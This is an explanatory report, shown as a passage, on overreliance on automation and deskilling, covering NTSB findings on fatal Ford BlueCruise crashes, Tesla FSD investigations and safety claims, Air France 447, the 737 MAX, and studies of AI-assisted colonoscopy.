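The car did not brake either. Ford had designed its cruise control not to slow for a stationary vehicle at speeds above 65 mph unless the sensors had previously detected that vehicle moving. Ford did this because the sensors can misidentify signs and bridges as stopped cars at long range, and braking suddenly for those would endanger the traffic behind. Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, acts only when the camera and radar together indicate a hazard with high confidence. Ford told investigators it did not expect current systems to reach that confidence for a stationary car at night and at highway speed.

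The owner's manual warned about the limits of these systems in general but did not mention the 65 mph restriction. A driver who had seen the car slow down for moving traffic many times could reasonably have expected it to slow down for a stopped car too.

The NTSB gave the driver's distraction and overreliance as the probable cause. It listed the system's inability to detect and respond to the Honda, and the Honda's position in the lane, as contributing factors. Nobody established why the Honda had stopped, but its driver had about four times the alcohol level at which Texas presumes a person is intoxicated.

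### Philadelphia: eyes forward, but on a phone

In the second crash, at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, the Ford's driver appeared to be looking at the road. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane of Interstate 95, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph and pushed it into the Prius. The crash killed the Prius driver, who was standing beside the Elantra, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out of the car.

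The road's shape allowed a clear view of the Elantra from at least 160 metres away. That gave the Ford's driver about five seconds to see it at her speed, and would have given her nearly eight at the 45 mph limit. Another car swerved around the stopped vehicles shortly before the crash and may have hidden them for part of that time, but the recording started too late to show for how long.

The monitoring system had warned this driver once, 26 seconds before the crash. For the last five seconds, it recorded her as looking through the windshield and classified her as attentive with high confidence. But a still image from two seconds before impact showed her holding a dark, rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators recreated her position in a car of the same model and had a volunteer look at a phone at the top of the wheel. The system consistently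 recorded him as looking through the windshield. Its camera faces the driver from the steering column and cannot see an object that blocks the view between the top of the wheel and the windshield.

The car's sensors registered a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, but with the lowest possible confidence, so the emergency brakes did not engage. The system requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, when the Elantra was less than seven metres away.

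Ford could have designed the car to limit its speed. BlueCruise can work with a cruise control that reads speed limits, but drivers don't have to turn that feature on, and those who do can choose a speed as much as 20 mph above the limit. Even with the feature on, the car could have gone 65 mph in this work zone. The NTSB named Ford's inadequate integration of the two systems as a contributing factor, along with the driver's speeding. It attributed the crash mainly to her drinking, possibly made worse by cannabis, and to distraction caused by her overreliance on the automation and misuse of it.

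### What driver monitoring can and cannot detect

Driver monitoring has improved since the first fatal crashes with partial driving automation. In the Tesla that crashed in Williston, Florida, in 2016, the system used the driver's force on the steering wheel as a measure of attention. It detected his hands for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on. Ford uses a camera to track where the driver is looking, which is a more relevant measure, and restricts hands-free driving to highways it has mapped in detail.

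A gaze camera records only where the eyes point, and a driver can look at a hazard without registering it. A study by Victor and colleagues (2018), cited by the NTSB, found that some drivers saw a hazard clearly and still did not brake because they expected the car to do it. A gaze camera would not have warned those drivers, because they were looking at the hazard. Ford also did not design its monitoring to detect drunkenness or drowsiness.

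Some of the gaps are easier to close. The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which rates cars for safety, expects the best-rated cars to warn drivers who look away for three seconds, or for a total of 10 seconds in any 30-second period. The driver has to look at the road for two full seconds to reset the total. Euro NCAP also expects the car's monitoring system to detect a phone held near the top of the steering wheel.

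With those settings, the Philadelphia driver should have received a warning about her phone. The San Antonio driver's last warning would have come at least two seconds earlier, and his 0.4-second glances at the road would not have reset the count of his time looking away. The NTSB calculated that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, although some of that time was part of a glance that began earlier. A cumulative warning might not have sounded in time, because he may have looked at the road for two seconds during a stretch that nobody recorded. Even if it had sounded, he might have gone back to the screen, as he had after each of two warnings in half a minute.

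In any system that relies on warnings, drivers can come to treat the warnings as routine. In a study of drivers on ordinary roads, cited by the NTSB, Mueller and colleagues (2025) found that drivers with systems that require hands on the wheel received a hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average. Drivers may respond to a warning that frequent as they would to a seat-belt chime, by doing the minimum that silences it.

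Designers can instead make it harder for drivers to stop paying attention. According to Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024), drivers stayed more engaged when the system shared the steering with them and kept the car less precisely in the centre of the lane. The finding fits the 1993 experiment, where people kept watching automation that was imperfect and changing. This approach cannot help with hands-free systems, which are popular because they require less of the driver.

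The NTSB made six new recommendations:

- Ford should make its monitoring warn about accumulated short glances, tell a look at the road from a look at a phone, and give warnings sooner.
- Ford should keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is active, and set tighter speed tolerances.
- NHTSA should require comparable driver monitoring in all new cars with partial driving automation.
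- NHTSA should require these cars to notify their manufacturer of serious crashes.
- NHTSA should require them to record how the automation was working.
- The Department of Transportation should issue guidelines for designing these systems, including maximum speeds.

The NTSB cannot compel anyone to follow its recommendations. Skores reports in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* that Ford promised to give them "serious consideration" and pointed out that investigators had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise".

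Ford's statement and the NTSB's criticism can both be true, because these crashes could happen without anything in either car breaking. The cruise control was working as designed when it drove towards a stationary car without slowing down, and the monitoring was working as designed when it restarted its timer, so a search for broken parts would miss both problems.

### When the car gives no warning

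NHTSA found the same kind of inattention in a much larger set of crashes. It reviewed 956 crashes in an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that it closed in April 2024, and set aside about half, often because the data were insufficient or another vehicle was at fault. In 211 of the rest, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle even though an attentive driver would have had time to respond. The agency concluded that Autopilot's checks on the driver were too weak given how much the system allowed the car to do. Tesla had by then recalled about two million cars for a software update that strengthened the checks, and NHTSA opened another inquiry into whether the update was adequate.

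A newer investigation concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, and a problem that better checks on drivers would not solve. Despite its name, FSD is also partial driving automation. It relies on cameras alone, and Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021. Glare and particles in the air can blind a camera, so Tesla added software to detect when a camera's view had deteriorated and warn the driver.

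NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which Tesla's FSD software might have failed. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD either did not detect the poor visibility or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes of this kind, and in each one FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

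These failures endanger even a driver who intends to respond to every warning. Suppose he looks at his phone but plans to take over as soon as the car alerts him. His plan works only if the car detects that it can no longer sense the road well, and alerts him early enough for him to look up, understand the situation and brake. If the car doesn't detect the problem, it gives no warning, and he takes the silence to mean that the road is clear. Obeying every alarm would not prevent this omission error. If the warning comes one second before impact at 74 mph, he has 33 metres left and will travel farther than that before he touches the brake.

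A driver who watches the road is more likely to notice glare or dust, but he cannot tell when it becomes too much for the car's cameras. If the car has handled low sun well on previous evenings, he has little reason to think tonight is different.

Tesla started work on an improved version of the software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened the previous November. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. When NHTSA wrote up its findings, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it. It also suspected that Tesla's internal data had missed some relevant crashes.

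On 18 March 2026, the agency upgraded the case from a preliminary evaluation, which had covered about 2.4 million cars, to an engineering analysis. An engineering analysis can lead to a recall, but opening one does not mean the agency has found the cars defective.

### Crashes with more than one explanation

Investigators infer overreliance from a driver's behaviour, because no instrument records it. The inference is fairly strong in San Antonio, where a driver who knew the system well and was apparently sober twice looked away from the road for five seconds at 75 mph, within about half a minute. Drivers without automation also look at navigation screens, but they can rarely look away for that long at that speed without drifting out of the lane, so the automation made this driver's behaviour possible.

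The evidence that overreliance caused the crash is weaker in Philadelphia. The NTSB estimated that the driver's blood alcohol was between 0.14 and 0.19 grams per decilitre when she crashed, roughly twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment. In 2023, crashes involving at least one drunk driver killed 12,429 people in the United States, and most of the cars involved presumably had no automation steering them. Without automation, the Philadelphia driver might still have hit the Elantra, or drifted into a barrier before she reached it. The NTSB never interviewed her and could not establish how well she knew BlueCruise. It inferred overreliance partly from how she held the phone, in a position where the system would not warn her.

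Alcohol and overreliance can act together. Alcohol impairs judgement, including the judgement of whether it is safe to stop watching, and a car that steers itself makes the consequences less obvious to the driver. The NTSB called these causes "potentially interacting". Nobody can say how much each contributed, since removing any one of them might have prevented the deaths. The driver might have braked if she had been sober, or even while drunk if she had not been holding a phone and had had three more seconds.

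In other crashes, the automation was in use but the driver did not rely on it too much. The NTSB found that a Tesla driver in a 2026 Texas crash had overridden the system's control of speed by pressing the accelerator. Such a crash may raise other questions, such as whether the driver pressed the pedal by mistake or understood what it would do. But it is not evidence that a driver let a failing system carry on, and counting it as overreliance would exaggerate the problem.

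### Why crash counts cannot settle which system is safer

NHTSA requires manufacturers to report serious crashes if partial driving automation was in use within 30 seconds before the crash. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 of these crashes, about 85% of the total, and Ford reported 35. These counts alone don't show that Tesla's system is about 70 times as dangerous as Ford's.

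The counts partly measure how well each company detects crashes involving its cars. Tesla learned of 83% of its reported crashes from data the cars transmitted. Ford had not designed its data collection to detect crashes. It found out about the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum, and about the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB called.

The counts also do not account for how far each company's customers drive with the automation on. A company whose customers drive 10 billion miles this way will have more crashes than one whose customers drive 100 million, even if its system is much safer. NHTSA does not collect these mileages and has stated that it does not adjust the counts for distance or driving conditions.

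Mileage alone would not be enough either, because some roads are safer than others. Suppose a system has one crash per million miles on highways and four on city streets, the same rates as people driving without it. If 90% of the system's miles are on highways, it will have 1.3 crashes per million miles overall. If only 40% of manual driving is on highways, manual driving will have 2.8. The system would appear to prevent more than half of all crashes, even though it is no safer than manual driving on either kind of road.

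Tesla has made much stronger claims than this evidence allows. In a U.S. Senate (2026) letter to NHTSA, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal relate that its chief financial officer reportedly called a car using FSD "10x safer" than one driven by a person, and that its chief executive, Elon Musk, displayed a chart claiming "85% less crashes". The senators, who draw largely on a Reuters investigation, object to how Tesla reached its figures:

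- Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag deployed, but compared them with national figures for crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed, which include many milder ones.
- It compared its cars with all cars on American roads, which are older on average and have fewer safety features.
- It counted a crash as involving FSD only if the system was on within the last five seconds, while NHTSA uses 30. A driver who takes over from a dangerous manoeuvre six seconds before a crash would not count.
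- It relied on data that the cars transmit, and a severe crash can destroy the transmitter.

Each of these choices would tend to make FSD look safer, so Tesla's figures cannot establish that it is safer than ordinary driving, though the choices don't show that it is more dangerous either. Even a fair figure would not describe what the car can do alone, because every mile in the data had a person in the driver's seat, and some of those people prevented crashes by taking over. If drivers read that the system is 10 times safer than they are and start watching less, the figure will no longer describe how they drive.

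The senators asked NHTSA to collect mileage, road types and operating conditions, and to require companies to disclose the data behind their safety claims. NHTSA has described its crash reports as an early warning of possible defects rather than a basis for comparing companies. They can do that without mileage data, since a few similar crashes are enough to justify an investigation, as they were for FSD in poor visibility.

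Cicchino (2024), of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, made a fairer comparison between Nissans and BMWs that had partial driving automation and the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features such as automatic emergency braking. After adjusting for differences such as headlight quality, the study found no lower crash rate in the cars with partial automation. The cars were 2013 to 2019 models, and the study compared them by whether they had the feature, not whether it was switched on, so it is weak evidence of how safe BlueCruise or FSD is today. It does suggest that buyers should think of these systems as a convenience until there is evidence that they reduce crashes.

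## Why it is hard to take back control

A driver who looks up from her phone to find a stopped car ahead has to work out what is happening before she can respond. Anyone taking back control has to understand the situation, and also needs skills they have kept in practice. Drivers seldom forget how to brake, but pilots, plant operators and doctors rely on skills that take years to learn and may fade while a machine does the work.

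### Bainbridge's argument

The classic statement of the problem comes from Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*. She was a psychologist writing mainly about supervised automation in process plants. Her argument runs as follows:

1. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator the rest, which includes watching the automation and rescuing the process when it fails.
2. Manual skill fades without use. A practised operator changes a plant's output smoothly, with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots the target and then overcorrects. An expert who has only watched for a long time may have become inexperienced again.
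3. Knowledge of the process fades too. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result.
4. An operator who isn't controlling the process has no detailed picture of its current state. Operators of manual plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.
5. Takeovers happen when something has gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual and less to do.

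Automation deprives operators of the practice and knowledge they need to take over, and then leaves them to do it at the hardest moment. The most successful automated systems may need the most investment in operator training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

Operators who have lost skill can overcorrect when a system responds slowly. Suppose a reactor is running hot, and extra coolant takes two minutes to lower the reading. A practised operator opens the valve by the right amount and waits. One who is out of practice sees no change after 30 seconds and opens it further, and two minutes later the reactor is too cold. That operator also can't tell whether the swing comes from the original fault or from the correction.

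Bainbridge thought that automation, rather than a person, should handle some failures. If a plant can shut down simply and cheaply, it should do so automatically. An aircraft in flight is a harder case because nobody can shut it down. If a failure develops within seconds, only an automatic response is fast enough. She wrote that nobody should build the process if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. If the process stays stable for several minutes, operators have time to think and can handle the failure themselves. For failures in between, they need responses that they have rehearsed many times on a realistic simulator.

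Her second premise had the least direct support. The studies she cited compared experienced operators with inexperienced ones and did not follow the same operators as they stopped practising. Later research would have to test whether experts in real jobs lose their skill, and how fast.

### What happens as automation does more

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) pooled 18 experiments to test how the degree of automation affects people. A system can handle any of four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The degree of automation is higher when the system handles later stages or does more of the work within a stage.

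As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved and workload fell, but people became less aware of what was happening and performed worse when the automation failed. These problems were most likely once a system went from analysing information to selecting an action.

That boundary is different from the one between a decision aid and supervised automation. Software that predicts a reactor's temperature for the next hour only analyses information. If it also recommends a valve setting, it has selected an action, even though the operator still has to turn the valve. Leaving the last step to the operator may therefore not keep them ready to work alone.

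Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone can use such data to predict performance in complex workplaces. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways nobody can deduce in advance. The meta-analysis gives good reason to expect a trade-off between routine performance and recovery from failure, but it doesn't show how large the trade-off would be in a particular cockpit or control room. Laboratory experiments also rarely last long enough for a skill to fade, so they mostly test the other half of Bainbridge's argument, that people lose track of the situation.

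### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. The BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, reconstructed what followed using flight recorders recovered from the seabed two years later, and published its final report in 2012.

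Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, but nothing else was wrong with the aircraft. The computers received inconsistent airspeed readings, so the autopilot and the automatic thrust control disconnected. The flight controls also switched to a mode that no longer prevented a stall, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift.

The co-pilot who was flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to nearly 38,000 feet, losing speed. About 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, a stall warning began to sound continuously. A pilot has to lower the nose to recover from a stall, but the co-pilot applied full thrust and kept pulling the nose up. The speed readings recovered within about a minute, but by then the aircraft was stalling. It hit the sea about four minutes and 20 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board.

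The crew noticed they had lost the speed readings. They did not connect this with the procedure for unreliable airspeed, in which pilots set a nose angle and engine power known to keep the aircraft safe without a speed reading. Neither co-pilot mentioned the stall warning, and the crew never identified the stall, even after the captain returned about a minute and a half into the emergency.

The aircraft's design made the diagnosis harder. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the data behind the stall warning as invalid, and the warning stopped. When the pilot then correctly lowered the nose, the speed rose and the warning came back. A crew that did not clearly understand the situation could easily have concluded that lowering the nose was the mistake.

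Neither co-pilot had been trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude or to handle unreliable airspeed readings there. They had little chance to learn on the job, because airlines generally keep the autopilot on at cruising altitude, where aircraft may pass only 1,000 feet above or below one another. Landing by hand is only partly useful as practice, because an aircraft handles differently in the thin air at that height.

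The accident closely fits Bainbridge's argument, except that deskilling means losing a skill one once had, and the BEA's findings suggest that these co-pilots had never properly learned the skill they needed. They also didn't overrely on the autopilot when it failed, since it disconnected and alerted them. Automation had done the work so dependably that neither their employer nor their daily flying had prepared them to do it themselves. One accident can't show that more training would have saved them, but the BEA recommended regular practice in handling stalls manually, including at high altitude.

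### The 737 MAX: pilots who did not rely on the automation

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX need a different explanation from Air France 447, although they are sometimes grouped with it as failures of pilots and automation. A function called MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. It relied on a single sensor, and Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual.

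In October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The captain countered it more than 20 times before the crew lost control, and the crash killed all 189 people on board. The pilots resisted the automation from the start, so advice to be more sceptical of it would not have helped them. They did not know why the nose kept dropping or how to make their corrections last.

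The second crew, on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, had more information. After the first crash, Boeing and the US regulator had told airlines to deal with such a fault by switching off the electric motor that moves the tail. The crew did so, but the aircraft was going so fast that they could not move the tail with the hand wheel. After they switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died. The high speed was partly due to piloting, since the engines had stayed near take-off power, so better handling might have helped. Even so, the crew had not relied too much on the automation. Boeing later changed the software so that it compares two sensors and limits how often and how strongly MCAS can act.

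Asiana Airlines Flight 214, which crashed while landing at San Francisco in 2013, is a much clearer case of overreliance. Ong, Merle and colleagues (2026) recount in *Flight rules for clinical AI* that the pilots trusted the automation to maintain their speed, unaware that they had set it so that it would not. The aircraft became too slow to stay in the air. The pilots would have found the problem if they had checked their airspeed, whereas the 737 MAX pilots already knew that their aircraft was diving.

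### Do pilots lose the ability to fly by hand?

Simulator studies can show how common lost skill is, which accident investigations can't because they leave out the flights on which pilots took over without difficulty. In one, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings a month, followed the correct path less precisely than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience did.

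The study compared different pilots at one point in time, so some of the gap could reflect other differences between long-haul and short-haul pilots. The gap still fits Bainbridge's second premise, that experience alone does not preserve a skill.

Casner and colleagues (2014) found a different pattern when they tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots' hand control and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even though many said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. That is closer to what went wrong on Air France 447, where the co-pilot could physically operate the controls but nobody understood what the aircraft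 was doing. If an airline only has its pilots steer by hand for a few minutes on a clear day, they may be practising the skill that fades least.

### A fall in unaided detection in Poland

Deskilling can be tested on a larger scale in doctors who perform colonoscopies than in pilots, because these doctors repeat one examination hundreds of times a year and record what they find. They look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and remove them. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI software can mark suspected growths on the video as the doctor moves the camera.

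Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres had introduced AI in late 2021 in a trial that switched it on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after they adjusted for patients' age and sex.

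The timing allows other explanations. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the second period. The centres used the spare capacity for patients on the waiting list, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. The patients from the waiting list may have had fewer adenomas, or doctors with fuller lists may have hurried. The records don't include how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they can't rule out hurrying. They also lack the reason for the examination in more than a third of cases.

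The examinations with AI make the result harder to interpret. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. A meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials, cited by Budzyń and colleagues, found that such software usually raises detection by about eight percentage points. A change in the patients or the workload could have lowered detection both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that exposure to AI weakens doctors' unaided work, so that trials comparing examinations with and without AI exaggerate its benefit. Their data are consistent with both explanations.

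It is also unclear how much harm the fall would do. The average number of advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, was almost the same in both periods, at 0.062 and 0.063 per examination. These growths were so rare in the study that a change of nearly half in either direction could have gone undetected.

### Lost skill or lost attention?

Deskilling through lack of practice is an odd explanation for what happened in Poland. The doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of nearly 28 years' experience. They also kept practising without AI. In the second period, 47% of the examinations in the study were unaided, and the number of unaided examinations was only 18% lower than before. Few skills used for decades disappear in three months when people keep practising them.

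A change in how the doctors searched is more plausible. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who regularly have AI support become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the screen when AI was marking growths. A doctor who has learned to wait for a coloured box may search less actively on days without AI. That would be complacency carried over from days with AI, and the doctor could still be as able to find adenomas as before.

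In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed a milder interpretation called skill reallocation. Doctors with a reliable aid may spend less effort on spotting growths and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about what they find. This is harmless while the aid works, but becomes unsafe if the hospital doesn't preserve doctors' ability to work without it. The study did not measure those tasks, so nobody knows whether the doctors improved at them. In their reply to the letter, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their study as generating a hypothesis rather than reaching definitive conclusions.

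### No lasting loss in Norway

A later study by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again, aiming for at least 100 examinations in each phase. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Polyps are growths of any kind, including adenomas.

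The six experienced doctors found such polyps in 28.3% of patients before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it. None of the differences was statistically significant. The seven less experienced doctors, who had each done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had AI. Their rate was 36.3% after AI was removed, but the patients in that period were older and fewer of them had inflammatory bowel disease. The doctors found fewer polyps in patients with that disease. After adjustment for such differences, almost none of the improvement remained, but the doctors had not lost the skill they had before AI.

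The table compares the two studies. An odds ratio below 1 means the odds of finding a growth were lower after exposure to AI than before.

| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Design** | Looked back at records from before and after AI arrived | Followed doctors through three planned phases, without randomising their order |
| **Exposure when tested unaided** | Still using AI on other days | AI removed |
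| **Outcome** | At least one adenoma of any size | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| **Unaided examinations, before and after** | 795 and 648 | Experienced: 1,075 and 1,045. Less experienced: 678 and 476 |
| **Odds ratio (95% confidence interval)** | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | Experienced: 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). Less experienced: 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

Pedersen and colleagues found no significant deskilling, but they did not rule it out. They planned the study to detect a change of five percentage points, from 30% to 35%. For the experienced doctors, the bottom of the confidence interval corresponds to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. A lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate is therefore unlikely in this group, but the study could easily have missed a loss of two or three points.

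The evidence on the less experienced doctors is weaker. Three of the seven did 25 examinations or fewer in the final phase. The group's final phase also came an average of about 17 months after its first. Junior doctors normally improve over that time, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

The Polish and Norwegian outcome measures also differ. A doctor who has started searching less actively might still see the larger growths but miss the tiny ones. That would lower the Polish measure but not the Norwegian one, which excludes growths under 5 millimetres. The steady rate of advanced adenomas in Poland is consistent with this, but is only weak evidence for it.

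The two results do not contradict each other. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect of exposure may disappear once the AI is gone, which would fit a change in attention better than a loss of skill. It's also possible that exposure had no effect in Poland, and that the patients or the workload caused the fall. A trial could separate these explanations by randomly assigning doctors to periods with and without AI and testing them unaided at several points. Budzyń and colleagues call for trials of this kind.

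Other research does little to settle whether AI erodes doctors' skill. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection held steady after AI was introduced, and the doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called the result a reassuring signal, but ordinary learning over the three years could again have masked a loss. Sánchez, reviewing AI and clinical reasoning more widely, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study, and considered it a signal that needs confirmation. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* concludes that nobody has yet established that AI erodes surgeons' manual skill.

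None of these colonoscopy studies fully tests a takeover, because the doctor holds the instrument throughout and knows from the start whether the AI is on. A pilot whose autopilot disconnects at night has to regain both flying skill and an understanding of the situation at the same time, within seconds. If the studies find no effect on doctors, that will be little evidence about pilots or plant operators.

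### Trainees who never acquire the skill

Experienced doctors learned to find adenomas before AI existed, but their successors may never learn to do it without AI. In *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025) distinguish deskilling from what they call upskilling inhibition, in which a person doesn't get the chance to develop a skill. Bainbridge reported the same worry about automated plants in 1983. The people monitoring the plants relied on skills they had gained by running them by hand, and later generations could not be expected to have those skills.

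Research that Pedersen and colleagues cite suggests that trainees need about 325 colonoscopies in men and 539 in women to reach an adequate detection rate. A trainee who has AI from the first day could complete all of them without ever searching a bowel without its prompts. Her results would look good, but neither she nor her supervisor would know how well she could perform without AI.

It is unclear whether this happens. Natali and colleagues reviewed 22 papers on deskilling in medicine. Six reported interviews about people's attitudes and beliefs, and the other 16 were reviews, essays or opinion pieces, so the literature is mostly about what professionals fear. The Norwegian study is somewhat reassuring, but all of its less experienced doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before it began. A proper test would compare the unaided performance of trainees who started with AI and trainees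 who started without it.

If the worry is justified, it is also more serious for trainees than for experts. An expert whose attention has drifted may recover it in weeks, but a trainee who never learned to search has no skill to recover. That trainee will later be the senior doctor others call when the system fails.

### Unaided practice and what it costs

Ong and colleagues, a group of eye doctors and safety experts from the airline Lufthansa, proposed in 2026 that medicine should copy aviation's response to this problem. Airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand on routine flights when the weather is good and the workload low. The group suggests that hospitals consider the following:

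- Clinicians would do a minimum amount of work without AI, and hospitals would track how well they do it.
- Hospitals would monitor how often clinicians agree with the AI, since constant agreement may be a sign of overreliance.
- Trainees might not get AI tools until they had reached basic competence without them.
- Clinicians would rehearse AI failures in simulators, and sometimes lose access to the AI at work without notice.

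They also recommend teaching clinicians how the systems work and where they fail. Pilots have a rule that when they no longer understand what the automation is doing, they step down to simpler levels of automation, or switch it off, until they understand it again.

When doctors practise on patients without AI, those patients lose whatever benefit the AI provides. Suppose a hospital does 1,000 colonoscopies a year and sets aside 100 for unaided practice. If AI raises detection by eight percentage points, as in the randomised trials, about eight of those 100 patients will leave with an undetected adenoma that the AI would have helped to find. If the practice completely prevents a six-point fall in unaided detection, the AI would have to be out of service for about 135 other examinations a year before the practice prevented as many missed diagnoses as it caused.

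Few hospitals would accept software that failed so often. Practising without AI could still be worthwhile if it made doctors better at noticing what the AI misses in the other 900 examinations. An improvement of less than one percentage point in those examinations would make up for the harm, but nobody has measured whether doctors do improve. The harm also depends on how much AI helps in ordinary practice, and many observational studies have found no benefit. If they are right, practising without AI does patients almost no harm, but the hospital has little reason to use the software.

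Simulators let doctors practise without putting patients at risk. According to Ong and colleagues, the European Union requires pilots to spend 48 hours in them every three years. The same rule would take 320 working hours a year from a department of 20 doctors, and the equipment and instructors would cost extra. Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so she recommended using simulators to teach general problem-solving strategies rather than fixed responses. The cardiac surgery review lists failures that surgeons could rehearse, including lost navigation, corrupted data, wrong prompts and algorithm output that conflicts with what the surgeon sees.

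It isn't known whether regular practice without AI would keep clinicians ready to work without it. Ong and colleagues argue by analogy with aviation, where they describe skill loss as predictable and reversible, but they don't present a trial of their proposals in medicine. The simulator results from long-haul pilots suggest that recent practice helps maintain precise hand control. In the Polish study, however, doctors' detection fell even though they were already doing almost half of their examinations without AI, far more than any hospital would set aside for practice. If the fall was real and AI caused it, that much unaided work was not enough to prevent it.

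Practice might work better with feedback, such as a second doctor who reviews the video and points out what the first one missed. It also has to include difficult cases. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, extend Bainbridge's idea to training, which can worsen the problem it is meant to fix. Practising only in easy conditions might do this by making people confident that they can take over without giving them the ability to do so when it matters.

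Monitoring individual clinicians is hard because it takes many examinations to detect a decline. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% in one doctor's unaided detection rate would take about 820 examinations before the fall and 820 after it. The doctors in the Polish study averaged 76 in total. A doctor who did one examination in 10 without AI would need to do more than 8,000 to reach 820 unaided ones, so the warning would come years late. A hospital could detect a problem sooner by pooling a whole department's results, but it would not learn whose work had changed. To assess individuals, it could have every doctor review, without AI, the same recorded examinations with known findings, including small and unusual growths.

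## How reliance on AI weakens the separate safeguards of an industrial plant

Chemical plants and refineries do not depend on a single operator taking over in time. Engineers surround a dangerous process with several protection layers, each meant to stop an accident if the others fail. A reactor that could overheat and burst might have four of them:

- Process control: a controller adjusts the coolant to keep the temperature in its normal range.
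- Alarm and operator response: if the temperature rises too far, an alarm sounds and an operator opens the coolant valve or stops the feed.
- Automatic shutdown: if the temperature keeps rising, a separate system stops the reaction without waiting for anybody.
- Physical containment: a relief valve releases excess pressure, and a wall around the reactor holds spilled liquid.

A plant's separate safeguards protect people well only if one fault cannot defeat several of them. Operators who rely on AI can lose that protection even when every safeguard is still in place, because the AI may use the same data as the equipment the operators are supposed to check.

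### How engineers calculate the protection

Engineers often use layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA) to decide whether a plant has enough safeguards. They estimate how often something will start an accident sequence, then multiply that by each safeguard's probability of failing. HSL, the laboratory of the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes the result as a frequency that engineers compare with a target (HSL, 2016). If the frequency is above the target, they add a safeguard or make an existing one more reliable.

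Suppose that some fault starts the reactor overheating 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years on average. The operator fails to respond one time in ten, and the shutdown system fails one time in a hundred. Leaving out containment, the calculation is:

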